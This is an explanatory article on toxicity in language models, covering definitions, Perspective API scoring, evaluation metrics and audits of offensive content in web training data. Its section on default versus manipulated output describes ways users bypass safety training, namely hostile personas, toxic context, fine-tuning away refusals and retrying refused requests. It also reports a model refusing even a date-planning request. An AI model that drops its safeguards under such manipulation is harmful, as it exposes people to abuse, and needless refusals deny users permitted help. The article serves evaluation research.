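# Toxicity in large language models: web training data, default refusal and manipulated output

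## What counts as toxic output and how a language model comes to produce it

In research on language models, toxicity means rude, hateful, abusive or sexually degrading language. A large language model is a program that writes by continuing text, which it learns to do from an enormous number of web pages, including forum quarrels, racist tirades and pornography. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them further to write politely. The chatbots mostly do, but users, operators and people who retrain the models have all found ways to bring back abusive output. How often researchers find toxic output depends partly on how they define it.

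### The usual definition and its neighbours

Much of the field's measurement of toxicity is based on Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. It takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw made it for comment sections, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* accordingly calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) applied the same score to machine-written text, and many later studies followed them. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, counted 241 papers that use or study the tool. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

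The second half of the definition, that a toxic comment is likely to make readers leave, is shaky. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), who removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds and found that those people then spent less time there. Toxic content evidently keeps some readers on a site, even if it drives others away. The public definition also requires both rudeness and a likely departure, whereas the instructions to the people who labelled the training comments let them mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone. This probably matters less for work on chatbots than for work on online discussion, since chatbot researchers mostly treat the score as a rough gauge of rudeness and abuse.

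*NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) notes that authors often use toxicity and several overlapping terms interchangeably. One of these terms is hate speech, which attacks people over a protected characteristic such as race or religion. "Your essay is garbage and so are you" is toxic but isn't hate speech. A courteous article arguing that some ethnic group is naturally inferior is hate speech on most definitions, even though it may contain nothing a moderator would call rude. *SMARTER* (2025) includes a dataset definition under which particular words do not make a text hateful and annotators should consider the context.

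Profanity is swearing, which need not be aimed at anyone, as when people swear with joy because their team has scored. According to *perspective package*, the documentation for an add-on that connects the R programming language to Perspective, the "sexually explicit" score covers references to sexual acts, body parts or other lewd content, so even a page of contraception advice could qualify. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* likewise lists toxic, derogatory, sexual, insulting and profane text as separate attributes. Dangerous instructions are a separate problem, since directions for making a bomb can be courteous, and a model that refuses all such requests could still insult the people who make them.

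Researchers group these categories in different ways. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), for instance, defines toxicity as hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. Two studies that report a "toxicity rate" may therefore have counted different things.

### Why pornography is on the list

Audits of web training data usually count pornography as undesirable, along with hate speech. This grouping needs some defence, because a description of consensual sex need not abuse anybody. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) audited part of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train their models. They argue, on practical grounds, that people would generally find it inappropriate for a language model to write explicit text in most situations. They concede that the right behaviour depends on the application, since a tool for romance novelists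 might have to produce erotica, which a talking toy should not do.

Luccioni and Viviano also cite research on the prevalence of sexual violence against women, especially women of colour, on pornography sites. One of their hate-speech detectors flagged many adult pages that mentioned violent acts towards particular ethnic groups. This argument about degradation is the stronger of the two.

Filters that search for sexual words to catch degrading text can also remove harmless text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that its developers removed adult sites by web address and ignored the wording of pages, partly because word lists had thrown out legal and medical text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) still found this problem in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, when they ran four training-data filters and three moderation models over web sentences that mention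 gender or regional origin. The automated systems flagged, for example, a critic's remark that a film's most compelling characters included a drag queen. Two linguistics students annotated a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged. That figure can't be generalized to the whole web, because there were only two annotators and the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, but it does show that filters' judgments can differ greatly from readers'.

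Written policies for chatbots also differ in how they treat sexual content. The harm policy in *SAGE* (2025) covers sexual descriptions "with or without consent". The policy in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) requires refusal for non-consensual scenarios and for anything explicit involving minors, but allows a toned-down answer to general adult requests. *BingoGuard* (2025) grades sexual text by severity, with educational material at the bottom and glorified sexual enslavement at the top. Chatbots' responses have varied as well. In *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, refused all 20 romantic and sexual role-play requests, including one to plan a date, while other systems wrote romantic or explicit scenes for some of them. A refusal to write erotica thus reflects a company's policy and doesn't measure how abusive the model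 is.

### Discussing harm and committing it

A page on suicide prevention and a page that promotes self-harm share much of their vocabulary. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, object that a plain split into safe and toxic confuses the two, and they add a middle group. Safe pages have nothing to do with the harm in question. Topical pages discuss it: they report, teach, warn or treat. Toxic pages commit it, by promoting the harm or helping it along. The categories look like this for the five subjects that Mendu and colleagues cover:

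| Subject | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Neutral record of an extremist movement | Promotion of racial hatred, organised harassment |
| Ideology | Analysis of why people believe conspiracy theories | Deliberate health disinformation |
| Sexual content | Clinical advice, education about consent | Exploitation, text that makes non-consensual acts seem normal |
| Illegal activity | Debate about drug policy | Detailed guides to fraud |
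| Self-harm | Recovery programmes, clinical guidelines | Romantic accounts of suicide |

People can apply this distinction fairly well. Two specialists labelled 491 web pages and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Pages that merely report somebody else's hateful statement are hard to label, and they also cause many of the automatic classifiers' mistakes.

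The right-hand column covers much more than rude or abusive language, so percentages from Mendu and colleagues are not comparable with percentages from Perspective. The treatment of pornography is again unclear. They describe toxic sexual content in terms of exploitation, non-consent and underage material, yet their example page is the front page of a pornography site, and explicit pornography makes up most of the sexual text they labelled toxic in Common Crawl. In practice the category seems to include pornography in general.

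### Same words, different verdict

Whether an insult is toxic can depend on the speaker, the target and their relationship. A woman texts "You absolute donkey" to her brother, who has locked himself out for the third time this month, and he laughs. The same message is likely to make someone leave the conversation when a stranger posts it under a teenager's first attempt at a song.

"You should all go home now" is kind when a ward manager says it to nurses at the end of a double shift, but hostile when a neighbour says it to a family that has just arrived from abroad, even though it contains no rude words.

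Perspective receives each sentence without its context, so it gives the sentence the same score no matter who is speaking. Hartmann and colleagues consider this one of the tool's basic faults.

The neighbour's remark is an example of implicit toxicity. *Jagged Judges* (2026) defines this as content that conveys a harmful message through coded language, dog whistles (phrases whose hostile meaning only insiders recognise), false claims or seemingly neutral statements that serve to marginalise or harm a group. *ToxiFrench* (2025) lists other forms, including hateful proposals made in a benevolent tone and prejudice presented as rigorous science. It also distinguishes quoting with endorsement from quoting without it, so the same sentence can deserve different labels when printed by a reporter and by a supporter. A model barred from using all slurs could still produce implicitly toxic text, and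 a measurement that relies on offensive words will tend to miss it.

### From web text to a reply

A language model doesn't handle text as whole words. Software first cuts the text into tokens, short strings that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The weather today is", the token "sunny" gets a high probability and "parliament" a tiny one. To write, the software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of many small predictions:

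P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Those probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Engineers feed the model a very large body of text. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token that came next in the text becomes slightly more probable. This lowers the average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens), which measures how well the model predicts the text, regardless of whether the text is toxic. If people on a forum regularly answer a certain kind of remark with abuse, the model lowers this average by giving abuse a high probability after such remarks.

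The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer requests. It can produce toxic text even from a harmless prompt. Gehman and colleagues gave five early models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, the first halves of sentences from the web. Depending on the model, 44 to 60 percent of the openings that Perspective rated non-toxic had at least one continuation out of 25 that scored as toxic. Some openings led all five models to produce highly toxic text, and the innocuous ones among them tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

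Newer base models behave similarly. Mendu and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families and found that they continued safe or topical openings with toxic text about 12 percent of the time, using the broad definition of toxic in the table above.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on judgements about which of two replies is better. Safety training is the part of this process that makes the model avoid harmful output, including toxic output. It changes the weights again, but the model still produces a set of probabilities for the next token. After a request for a racist joke, the opening words of a refusal now have a high probability and the opening words of the joke a low one. The joke is still possible, though, and its probability may not stay low if the preceding tokens are different.

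The company that deploys the model can then add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages. An airline might use one to set its chatbot's name, tone and permitted subjects. The model processes these instructions as more tokens at the start of the text, and they shift the probabilities of every token that follows.

The last step is choosing a token. Greedy decoding, which Mendu and colleagues used in their tests, always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often. Gehman and colleagues used a variant called nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. This method keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9 and draws from that set. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, it keeps the first three.

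Because a language model samples its replies, one clean reply to a prompt is weak evidence that others will be clean. If 3 in every 100 replies are toxic, a single try has a 97 percent chance of being clean, but over 25 independent tries, the chance of at least one toxic reply is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53 percent. So although Gehman and colleagues found 44 to 60 percent, the share of all replies that were toxic could have been far smaller.

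### Default behaviour and what a model can still write

Default behaviour is what a safety-trained model does with no persona, special instruction or further training added. Part of the difference between what a model writes by default and what it could write is deliberate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduces the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The framework separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from a larger set of defaults. The hard rules prohibit helping with a bomb. The policy against abuse has lower authority, so the model should generally comply if a user asks it to roast them.

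According to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the framework treated erotica similarly, allowing it in appropriate contexts and prohibiting outright only sexual content involving minors. The developer of a model that follows such a framework intends it to be able to insult people, even if it never does so unasked.

Other departures from the default go against the developer's wishes. Somebody may assign the model a hostile persona or fill its context with text that abuse is likely to follow. Somebody with access to the weights may fine-tune the model (train it further on a small dataset) until it is no longer likely to refuse. The result is called manipulated output. Producing it need not require the model to learn anything new, because pretraining already made abuse a probable continuation in some contexts. Safety training might remove that ability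 or only make its use rare. Tests of default behaviour cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the model refuses in the same way in both cases.

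## How toxicity is scored

A language model can answer the same prompt politely one time and abusively the next, so researchers judge it by thousands of outputs, sampling several for each prompt. That is more than people can comfortably read, so researchers use a classifier to give each output a toxicity score from 0 to 1. They count an output as toxic if its score reaches some threshold, and combine the results into one figure for the model.

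Gehman and colleagues set a pattern that many later studies follow. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. This deliberately overrepresented toxic sentences, which are fairly rare online. Each model continued the first half of each sentence 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens per continuation. Perspective scored each continuation without the prompt, so "belong in a zoo" would get the same score whether the prompt had mentioned penguins or immigrants.

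Gehman and colleagues counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. Mendu and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.4, and Hartmann and colleagues found that other researchers used cut-offs such as 0.7, often without reporting them. If most of a model's outputs scored around 0.6, most would count as toxic at the first two cut-offs but not at 0.7.

### What a score of 0.9 means

Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments that people had rated on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", according to the forum software company Discourse, which quotes Jigsaw's website. The version that Gehman and colleagues used was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its AUC was 0.97, meaning a randomly chosen toxic comment had a 97 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A later version covered 18 languages and was trained on 38 million records,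 according to Hartmann and colleagues.

A Perspective score is the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as having a given attribute, such as toxicity, according to Perspective's documentation as quoted by a GitHub user. The score does not measure severity, so a text that scores 0.8 is not twice as toxic as one that scores 0.4. "You're an idiot" might score 0.95 because nearly everybody would call it toxic, while a calmly worded threat might score 0.6 because some readers would miss it, even though the threat is much worse.

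The score may not be a good estimate of the probability that a comment is toxic. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a probability because Jigsaw calibrated the classifier with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls from the classifier's raw outputs to the share of comments that were toxic. If the calibration works, about 90 percent of comments that score 0.9 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike real collections of text.

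When toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common, a classifier score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 5 percent of a chatbot's replies are toxic, and the classifier otherwise works just as well on those replies, the odds for a reply that scores 0.9 are 9 × 5/95, or about 0.47 to 1, which is a probability of about 32 percent. The less often a model produces toxic replies, the larger the share of its high-scoring replies that will be false alarms.

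Perspective may also work less well on machine-written text than on the human comments it was trained on. Three researchers on Gehman's team judged the toxicity of 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. Their judgements correlated with Perspective's scores at 0.83 for the web documents but only 0.65 for the GPT-2 outputs. The samples are small, but the difference is large enough to be worrying.

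### From scores to a figure for a model

Suppose there are N prompts and k sampled outputs for each, and let sᵢⱼ be the score of output j for prompt i. The two figures that Gehman and colleagues report are:

Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

Toxicity probability = (1/N) × (number of prompts i for which maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5)

For instance, the outputs for one prompt might score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and those for another 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of each prompt's highest score, 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.5. The toxicity probability is also 0.5, because one of the two prompts had a toxic output. The toxic fraction is one in six, because only one of the six outputs was toxic. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) uses all three measures.

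As the earlier example of 3 toxic replies in 100 showed, toxicity probability can be much higher than the share of outputs that are toxic. Running the same calculation backwards gives an estimate of that share. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a toxicity probability of 0.48 over 25 samples when the prompts were non-toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk p of a toxic output, then:

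1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.48

(1 − p)²⁵ = 0.52

p = 1 − 0.52^(1/25) ≈ 0.026

So about 2.6 percent of the outputs would have been toxic. Prompts don't all carry the same risk, however, and this makes 2.6 percent a lower bound on the average. Once a prompt is already likely to yield at least one toxic output in 25 tries, raising its risk further adds a lot of toxic outputs but hardly changes the toxicity probability. Suppose half the prompts never lead to toxic text and the other half do so 12 percent of the time. The risky half would then have a toxicity probability of about 0.96, which again gives 0.48 overall, but the average share of toxic outputs would be 6 percent. In the extreme case, 48 percent of prompts always lead to toxic text and the rest never do, so the average is 48 percent. (In mathematical terms, 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ is a concave function of p, and the bound follows from Jensen's inequality.)

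GPT-2 is long obsolete. Mendu and colleagues tested newer base models and found 12 percent, but this figure is not comparable with GPT-2's 0.48 because they took only one continuation per prompt.

The number of samples also affects expected maximum toxicity. With no prompt, GPT-2 scored 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100, because the same model had more chances to produce something toxic.

Chatbots need another measure because they can refuse. In Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, the researchers noticed that ChatGPT would sometimes decline a request for abuse and then comply with the same request on another try. They therefore repeated each request and calculated:

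Probability of responding = attempts that the model answers ÷ all attempts

A high response rate is worrying only when the request is for something toxic. ChatGPT answered 99 percent of requests to say something good about a person, group or activity, as one would hope. An answer to a hostile request may still be fairly mild, so Deshpande and colleagues also scored the answers with Perspective.

### Measuring the gap between default and manipulated output

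Let D be a model's score on a toxicity measure by default, and M its score on the same measure after manipulation. The gap can be a difference, M − D, or a ratio, M/D. In Deshpande and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT in March 2023, D was 0.11 and M was 0.64 for one hostile persona, so the difference is 0.53 and the ratio is 5.8. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and the figures here only illustrate the arithmetic.

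The difference between the manipulated score (M) and the default score (D) is usually a safer measure than their ratio, which changes more with small errors in D. Deshpande and colleagues give a margin of 0.02 either way on D. With M at 0.64, a D of 0.09 gives a ratio of 7.1 and a difference of 0.55, while a D of 0.13 gives a ratio of 4.9 and a difference of 0.51. A model that is almost never toxic by default can also have a very large ratio even if manipulation has little effect. The difference alone doesn't show whether a model went from 0.01 to 0.21 or from 0.5 to 0.7, so it is best to report D and M as well.

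Both D and M depend on how many outputs researchers sample. Deshpande and colleagues sampled five answers for each combination of persona and subject and reported the highest score. To see what this does, imagine a chatbot whose toxic replies all score 0.6 and whose other replies all score 0.05. By default 2 percent of its replies are toxic, and after manipulation 40 percent are. The average highest score is then:

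| Samples per prompt | Default | Manipulated | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.061 | 0.270 | 0.209 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.103 | 0.557 | 0.454 | 5.4 |
| 25 | 0.268 | 0.600 | 0.332 | 2.2 |

Taking the highest of several scores raises D and M or leaves them unchanged. With five samples, the difference and the ratio also grow. With 25 samples they shrink again, because the manipulated score has reached its ceiling while the default score is still rising. Most of the imaginary chatbot's manipulated replies are harmless, yet its figures for five samples are close to the real ones for ChatGPT. A score of 0.64 for the worst of five answers therefore doesn't show that a typical answer was toxic.

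### False alarms and missed abuse

In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such errors to the training data, where an audit found that most comments containing terms for race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. The classifier had apparently learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse. Jigsaw disclosed the problem and ran a public competition to address it.

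According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective also disproportionately flags African American English, reclaimed slurs and writing by or about LGBTQ people. Academic classifiers show a similar pattern for African American English. Gehman and colleagues blame such errors partly on detectors' reliance on individual words, such as swear words and slurs. Jigsaw has not documented who labelled the comments or how, so outsiders can't tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts caused the disparity. Because of this disparity, a model that writes kindly about gay people could score worse than one that avoids the subject.

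Classifiers that rely on individual words also miss some toxic text. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech. ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, was built to train and test classifiers on such text, and most of its hateful statements contain no slurs or swearing. Perspective also does poorly on some related tasks, such as detecting incivility. It wasn't quite designed for this, but researchers have used it that way. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's F1 score did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that belong in the category) and recall (the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags), and a perfect score is 1. Perspective's performance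 also varies between languages. It gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

Web pages cause further trouble because of their length. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say its documentation omits. Anyone who submits a whole page therefore gets a score for its opening paragraph. Mendu and colleagues avoided this when they tested Perspective on TTP-Eval, their set of 491 labelled web pages. They cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and used the highest score. They compared Perspective with their own classifier, TTP, which is a detailed prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and repeated the comparison on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had published for testing moderation tools:

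| Classifier | Precision, web pages | Recall, web pages | Precision, short texts | Recall, short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| TTP with GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Perspective missed about half of the toxic web pages. It missed nearly as many of the toxic short texts, so length is probably not the main reason once the pages are split into shorter pieces. Mendu and colleagues point to its coverage. Jigsaw trained Perspective mostly to detect hate, sexual content and bias, but the texts TTP-Eval counts as toxic also include guides to fraud and health disinformation, which Perspective was not meant to detect.

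The comparison also favours TTP because Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out candidate pages for the test set and refined their prompt to work well with that model. With Google's Gemini 2 Flash, the same prompt had a recall of 0.55, hardly better than Perspective's. Recall was 0.23 with Gemma 2 and only 0.03 with a version of DeepSeek's R1. A classifier built on a large language model can therefore beat Perspective on a broad definition of harm, but its accuracy may not carry over to another model.

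### Readers who disagree

Some of the errors above are errors only if there is a correct label, but people often disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. People who identify as LGBTQ+, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Jigsaw lists research showing that raters' identities have a statistically significant effect on how they label comments about identity.

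Averaging these judgements hides disagreement between readers. A comment could score 0.5 because everybody finds it borderline, or because half of readers find it vile and the other half find it funny. A company might reasonably treat the two cases differently, especially if the half who object are the people the comment is about.

Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, try to estimate how sensitive each person is. They use PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. For each person and each of six Perspective attributes, such as insult or threat, they calculate:

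sensitivity = Σ (d × t) ÷ Σ d, where d = 1 − rating/100

Here t is a response's Perspective score on the attribute, and the sums run over all the responses the person rated. Suppose someone gives 0 to a response with a toxicity score of 0.4 and 80 to a response with a score of 0.1. The weights d are 1 and 0.2, so the person's sensitivity is (0.4 + 0.02)/1.2 = 0.35.

This is a rough measure. Someone who doesn't care about toxicity and gives every response the same middling rating would get the plain average of the scores, 0.25 in this example, and a higher value if the responses were more toxic. People also dislike responses for being wrong or boring. Diaconescu and colleagues call the result a proxy and acknowledge that they infer sensitivity from automatic scores and never asked people about it directly.

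They then tried seven ways of tailoring the output of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, to individual people without retraining it. All seven brought the output's Perspective scores 28 to 47 percent closer to those of the response each person had preferred. The method with the largest improvement, which adds instructions and examples to the prompt, was among the worst at matching a person's particular sensitivities. Much of its improvement seems to have come from making the text milder for everyone. The study is stronger evidence that people's tastes differ than that their personal thresholds can yet be measured.

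### Scores that change, and a service that is closing

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective over the years, partly because slurs and coded language change. It gave researchers no version numbers to cite and told users that it could not announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect in February 2023 by rescoring the unchanged text of the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, or 46 percent (the paper's text gives 49 percent). The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more had fallen from 25,000 to about 5,200.

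Updates like this can make a new technique look better than it is. Pozzobon and colleagues used the newer version of Perspective to rescore the outputs of UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic whose results had been published only months before. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2 to 23.6 percent. A team that scored its own method with the newer version and compared it with UDDIA's published figure could have reported a large improvement even if its method was no better.

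Rescoring also changed the rankings. HELM, a benchmark that Stanford researchers keep adding models to, had scored each model's outputs when the model was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models at the same time, the fraction rated toxic changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Those models are now obsolete, but the same problem applies to any comparison of scores from different dates. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the outputs with the date of scoring, so that others can rescore them.

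Perspective will close at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February and will not help users move to another service. In its announcement, Jigsaw names no successor and mentions only that "various tools" inspired by Perspective exist.

Hartmann and colleagues found problems with every alternative to Perspective they examined. Detoxify, the most widely used open one, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it shares Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, just as Jigsaw could with Perspective. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users supply their own definition in a prompt, so two teams using the same tool may measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that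 researchers can compare future classifiers with it. For new studies, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights and a fixed version.

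## Offensive and pornographic material in web training data

Classifiers that score a model's output for toxicity can also score its training data. Mendu and colleagues used classifiers of this kind to label three million web pages and found that 2 to 4 percent were toxic, depending on the dataset. In a dataset of 365 million pages, 2 percent is more than 7 million pages. How much of this material a model trains on depends on what its developers remove from the web crawl before training.

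### From the crawl to the training set

Common Crawl publishes a new release about once a month. Each contains 200 to 300 terabytes of text, according to Luccioni and Viviano, and the one for November and December 2020 covers 2.6 billion pages. Developers discard much of this text before training. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes this filtering for C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which comes from the April 2019 release and was used to train Google's T5 model.

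C4 includes a web page only if a language detector classifies it as English with a probability of at least 0.99. The filtering software deletes every line that has fewer than three words or lacks a closing punctuation mark, which removes menus and buttons. It discards any page that has fewer than five sentences or contains placeholder text. It also discards any page that contains a word from a public blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", so one obscenity in the last reply of a car-repair forum thread is enough to remove the whole thread.

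The April 2019 release had 1.1 billion English pages. The other filters cut these to 395 million, and the blocklist cut them to 365 million. The other rules that Dodge and colleagues list concern a page's form, so a carefully punctuated racist essay can pass all of them.

Many developers also remove copies, because a rant that appears on a hundred sites would otherwise count a hundred times in training. Near-copies are harder to find than exact ones. Gehman and colleagues looked for them across two datasets with a standard technique. They cut each document into overlapping strings of five characters, then divided the number of distinct strings that two documents shared by the number that occurred in either. They counted a ratio of at least 0.9 as a match.

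Another kind of filter ranks pages by perplexity. Developers train a small language model on text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and measure how badly it predicts each web page:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Text that resembles Wikipedia gets a low perplexity. Luccioni and Viviano tested perplexity as a filter by dividing their pages into three equal groups. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 3.11 percent of the group with the highest perplexity and 0.42 percent of the group with the lowest, so the filter would remove a lot of pornography. It was nearly useless against hate speech, which one detector flagged in 5.66 percent of the highest group and 5.77 percent of the lowest, presumably because people can write hateful articles in ordinary prose.

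Some developers use a toxicity classifier instead. The recipe for Dolma, an open dataset of about 3 trillion tokens, includes one trained on Jigsaw's data, according to Stranisci and colleagues.

### How much is left

The main recent evidence comes from Mendu and colleagues, who took a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer web dataset. GPT-4o labelled every page with the TTP prompt, which applies their broad definition of toxic and keeps topical pages separate. The table gives the share of pages in each category:

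| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all subjects | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideology | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: illegal activity | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Topical, all subjects | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Topical: sexual content | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

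The first row makes FineWeb look almost as bad as the raw crawl, but much of its toxic material is neither abusive nor pornographic. Its largest category is self-harm, which in this audit consists mostly of extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts. The rows for sexual content and for hate and violence are closest to what most people mean by toxic language. Together they come to at most 2.4 percent of Common Crawl, 0.8 percent of C4 and 1.2 percent of FineWeb. (A page can fall into both categories, so the true totals may be slightly lower.)

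About 4.1 percent of the pages in Common Crawl are toxic and 2.2 percent are toxic because of sexual content, so sexual content accounts for about 54 percent of the toxic pages. In the text of their paper, however, Mendu and colleagues write that explicit pornography makes up 78 percent of "overall toxic content" there. Both figures can't be right if they refer to the same thing. Most likely, 78 percent is pornography's share of the toxic sexual pages, which would make it about 1.7 percent of the crawl.

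The labels also contain errors. If GPT-4o's precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.79 on the hand-labelled test pages held for Common Crawl, the corrected figure would be about 4.5 percent (4.1 × 0.87/0.79). They probably don't hold exactly, because toxic pages were far more common in the test set than on the web, and many of the other test pages were difficult cases. The figures for sexual content are the most trustworthy, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87. For hate and violence, recall was only 0.61, so the 0.2 and 0.3 percent in the table may well be too low.

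Luccioni and Viviano's older audit covered 1 percent of the files in the 2020 release, or 5,835,339 pages after filtering by language. They used three methods to estimate how common hate speech was. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24 percent of pages, and HateSonar, a simpler statistical classifier, flagged 4.02 percent. The third method, a search for terms from a list of hateful expressions, found at least three of them on 6.38 percent of pages.

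The three methods produced similar totals but often flagged different pages. The word list mostly found slurs, whereas HateSonar also flagged debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories about race. Each method found clear hate speech that others missed, so the similar totals are weak evidence that any of them is accurate.

To detect sexual content, Luccioni and Viviano used only a list of terms taken from adult sites. It matched 2.36 percent of pages at least once, 1.36 percent at least three times and 0.73 percent at least ten times. The last group probably has the smallest share of medical pages and news reports, though it would exclude a pornographic page with little text.

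Gehman and colleagues audited two datasets of web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the first, WebText. The second, OpenWebText, is an open imitation of WebText made from pages linked in posts with a popularity score of at least 3. Each has about 8 million documents. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.5 or more to 4.3 percent of WebText and 2.1 percent of OpenWebText. WebText had the higher share even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit communities. Blocking those communities doesn't remove abusive pages that are linked in other communities.

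Gehman and colleagues also traced where the links came from and found that at least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, about 3 percent, had appeared in communities that Reddit later banned or quarantined (put behind a warning and special access requirements). WebText has no record of its sources, but they found at least 63,000 such documents in it by matching its documents with OpenWebText's. At least 40,000 of those had appeared in The_Donald, a quarantined community of Donald Trump's supporters, and 4,000 in WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. Pages posted in such communities were more often toxic than others, but many links there lead to news articles, so a page posted there isn't necessarily hateful. Toxicity was also more common on news sites with poor ratings for factual reliability.

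Books are not necessarily cleaner than the web. GPT-1 was trained on a collection of English books, and Perspective rated 9.1 percent of a random sample of 100,000 sentences from that collection as toxic. In one of the examples Gehman and colleagues print, a character in a novel screams insults at another. A reader would be unlikely to call the novel abusive because of this, but a model still learns to predict the character's words.

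### Why these figures are not a trend

The audits do not show that the web has become less hateful or more pornographic, although the figure for hate falls from about 5 percent of pages in the 2020 crawl to 0.2 percent in the 2025 audit, and the figure for pornography rises from 1.36 to 2.2 percent. The two hate figures cover different kinds of pages. Luccioni and Viviano counted pages that resembled hateful tweets or contained several hateful terms, and their detectors could flag a page for quoting or debating racism. Mendu and colleagues counted only pages that promote hatred or violence, and classed reports and analysis as topical pages.

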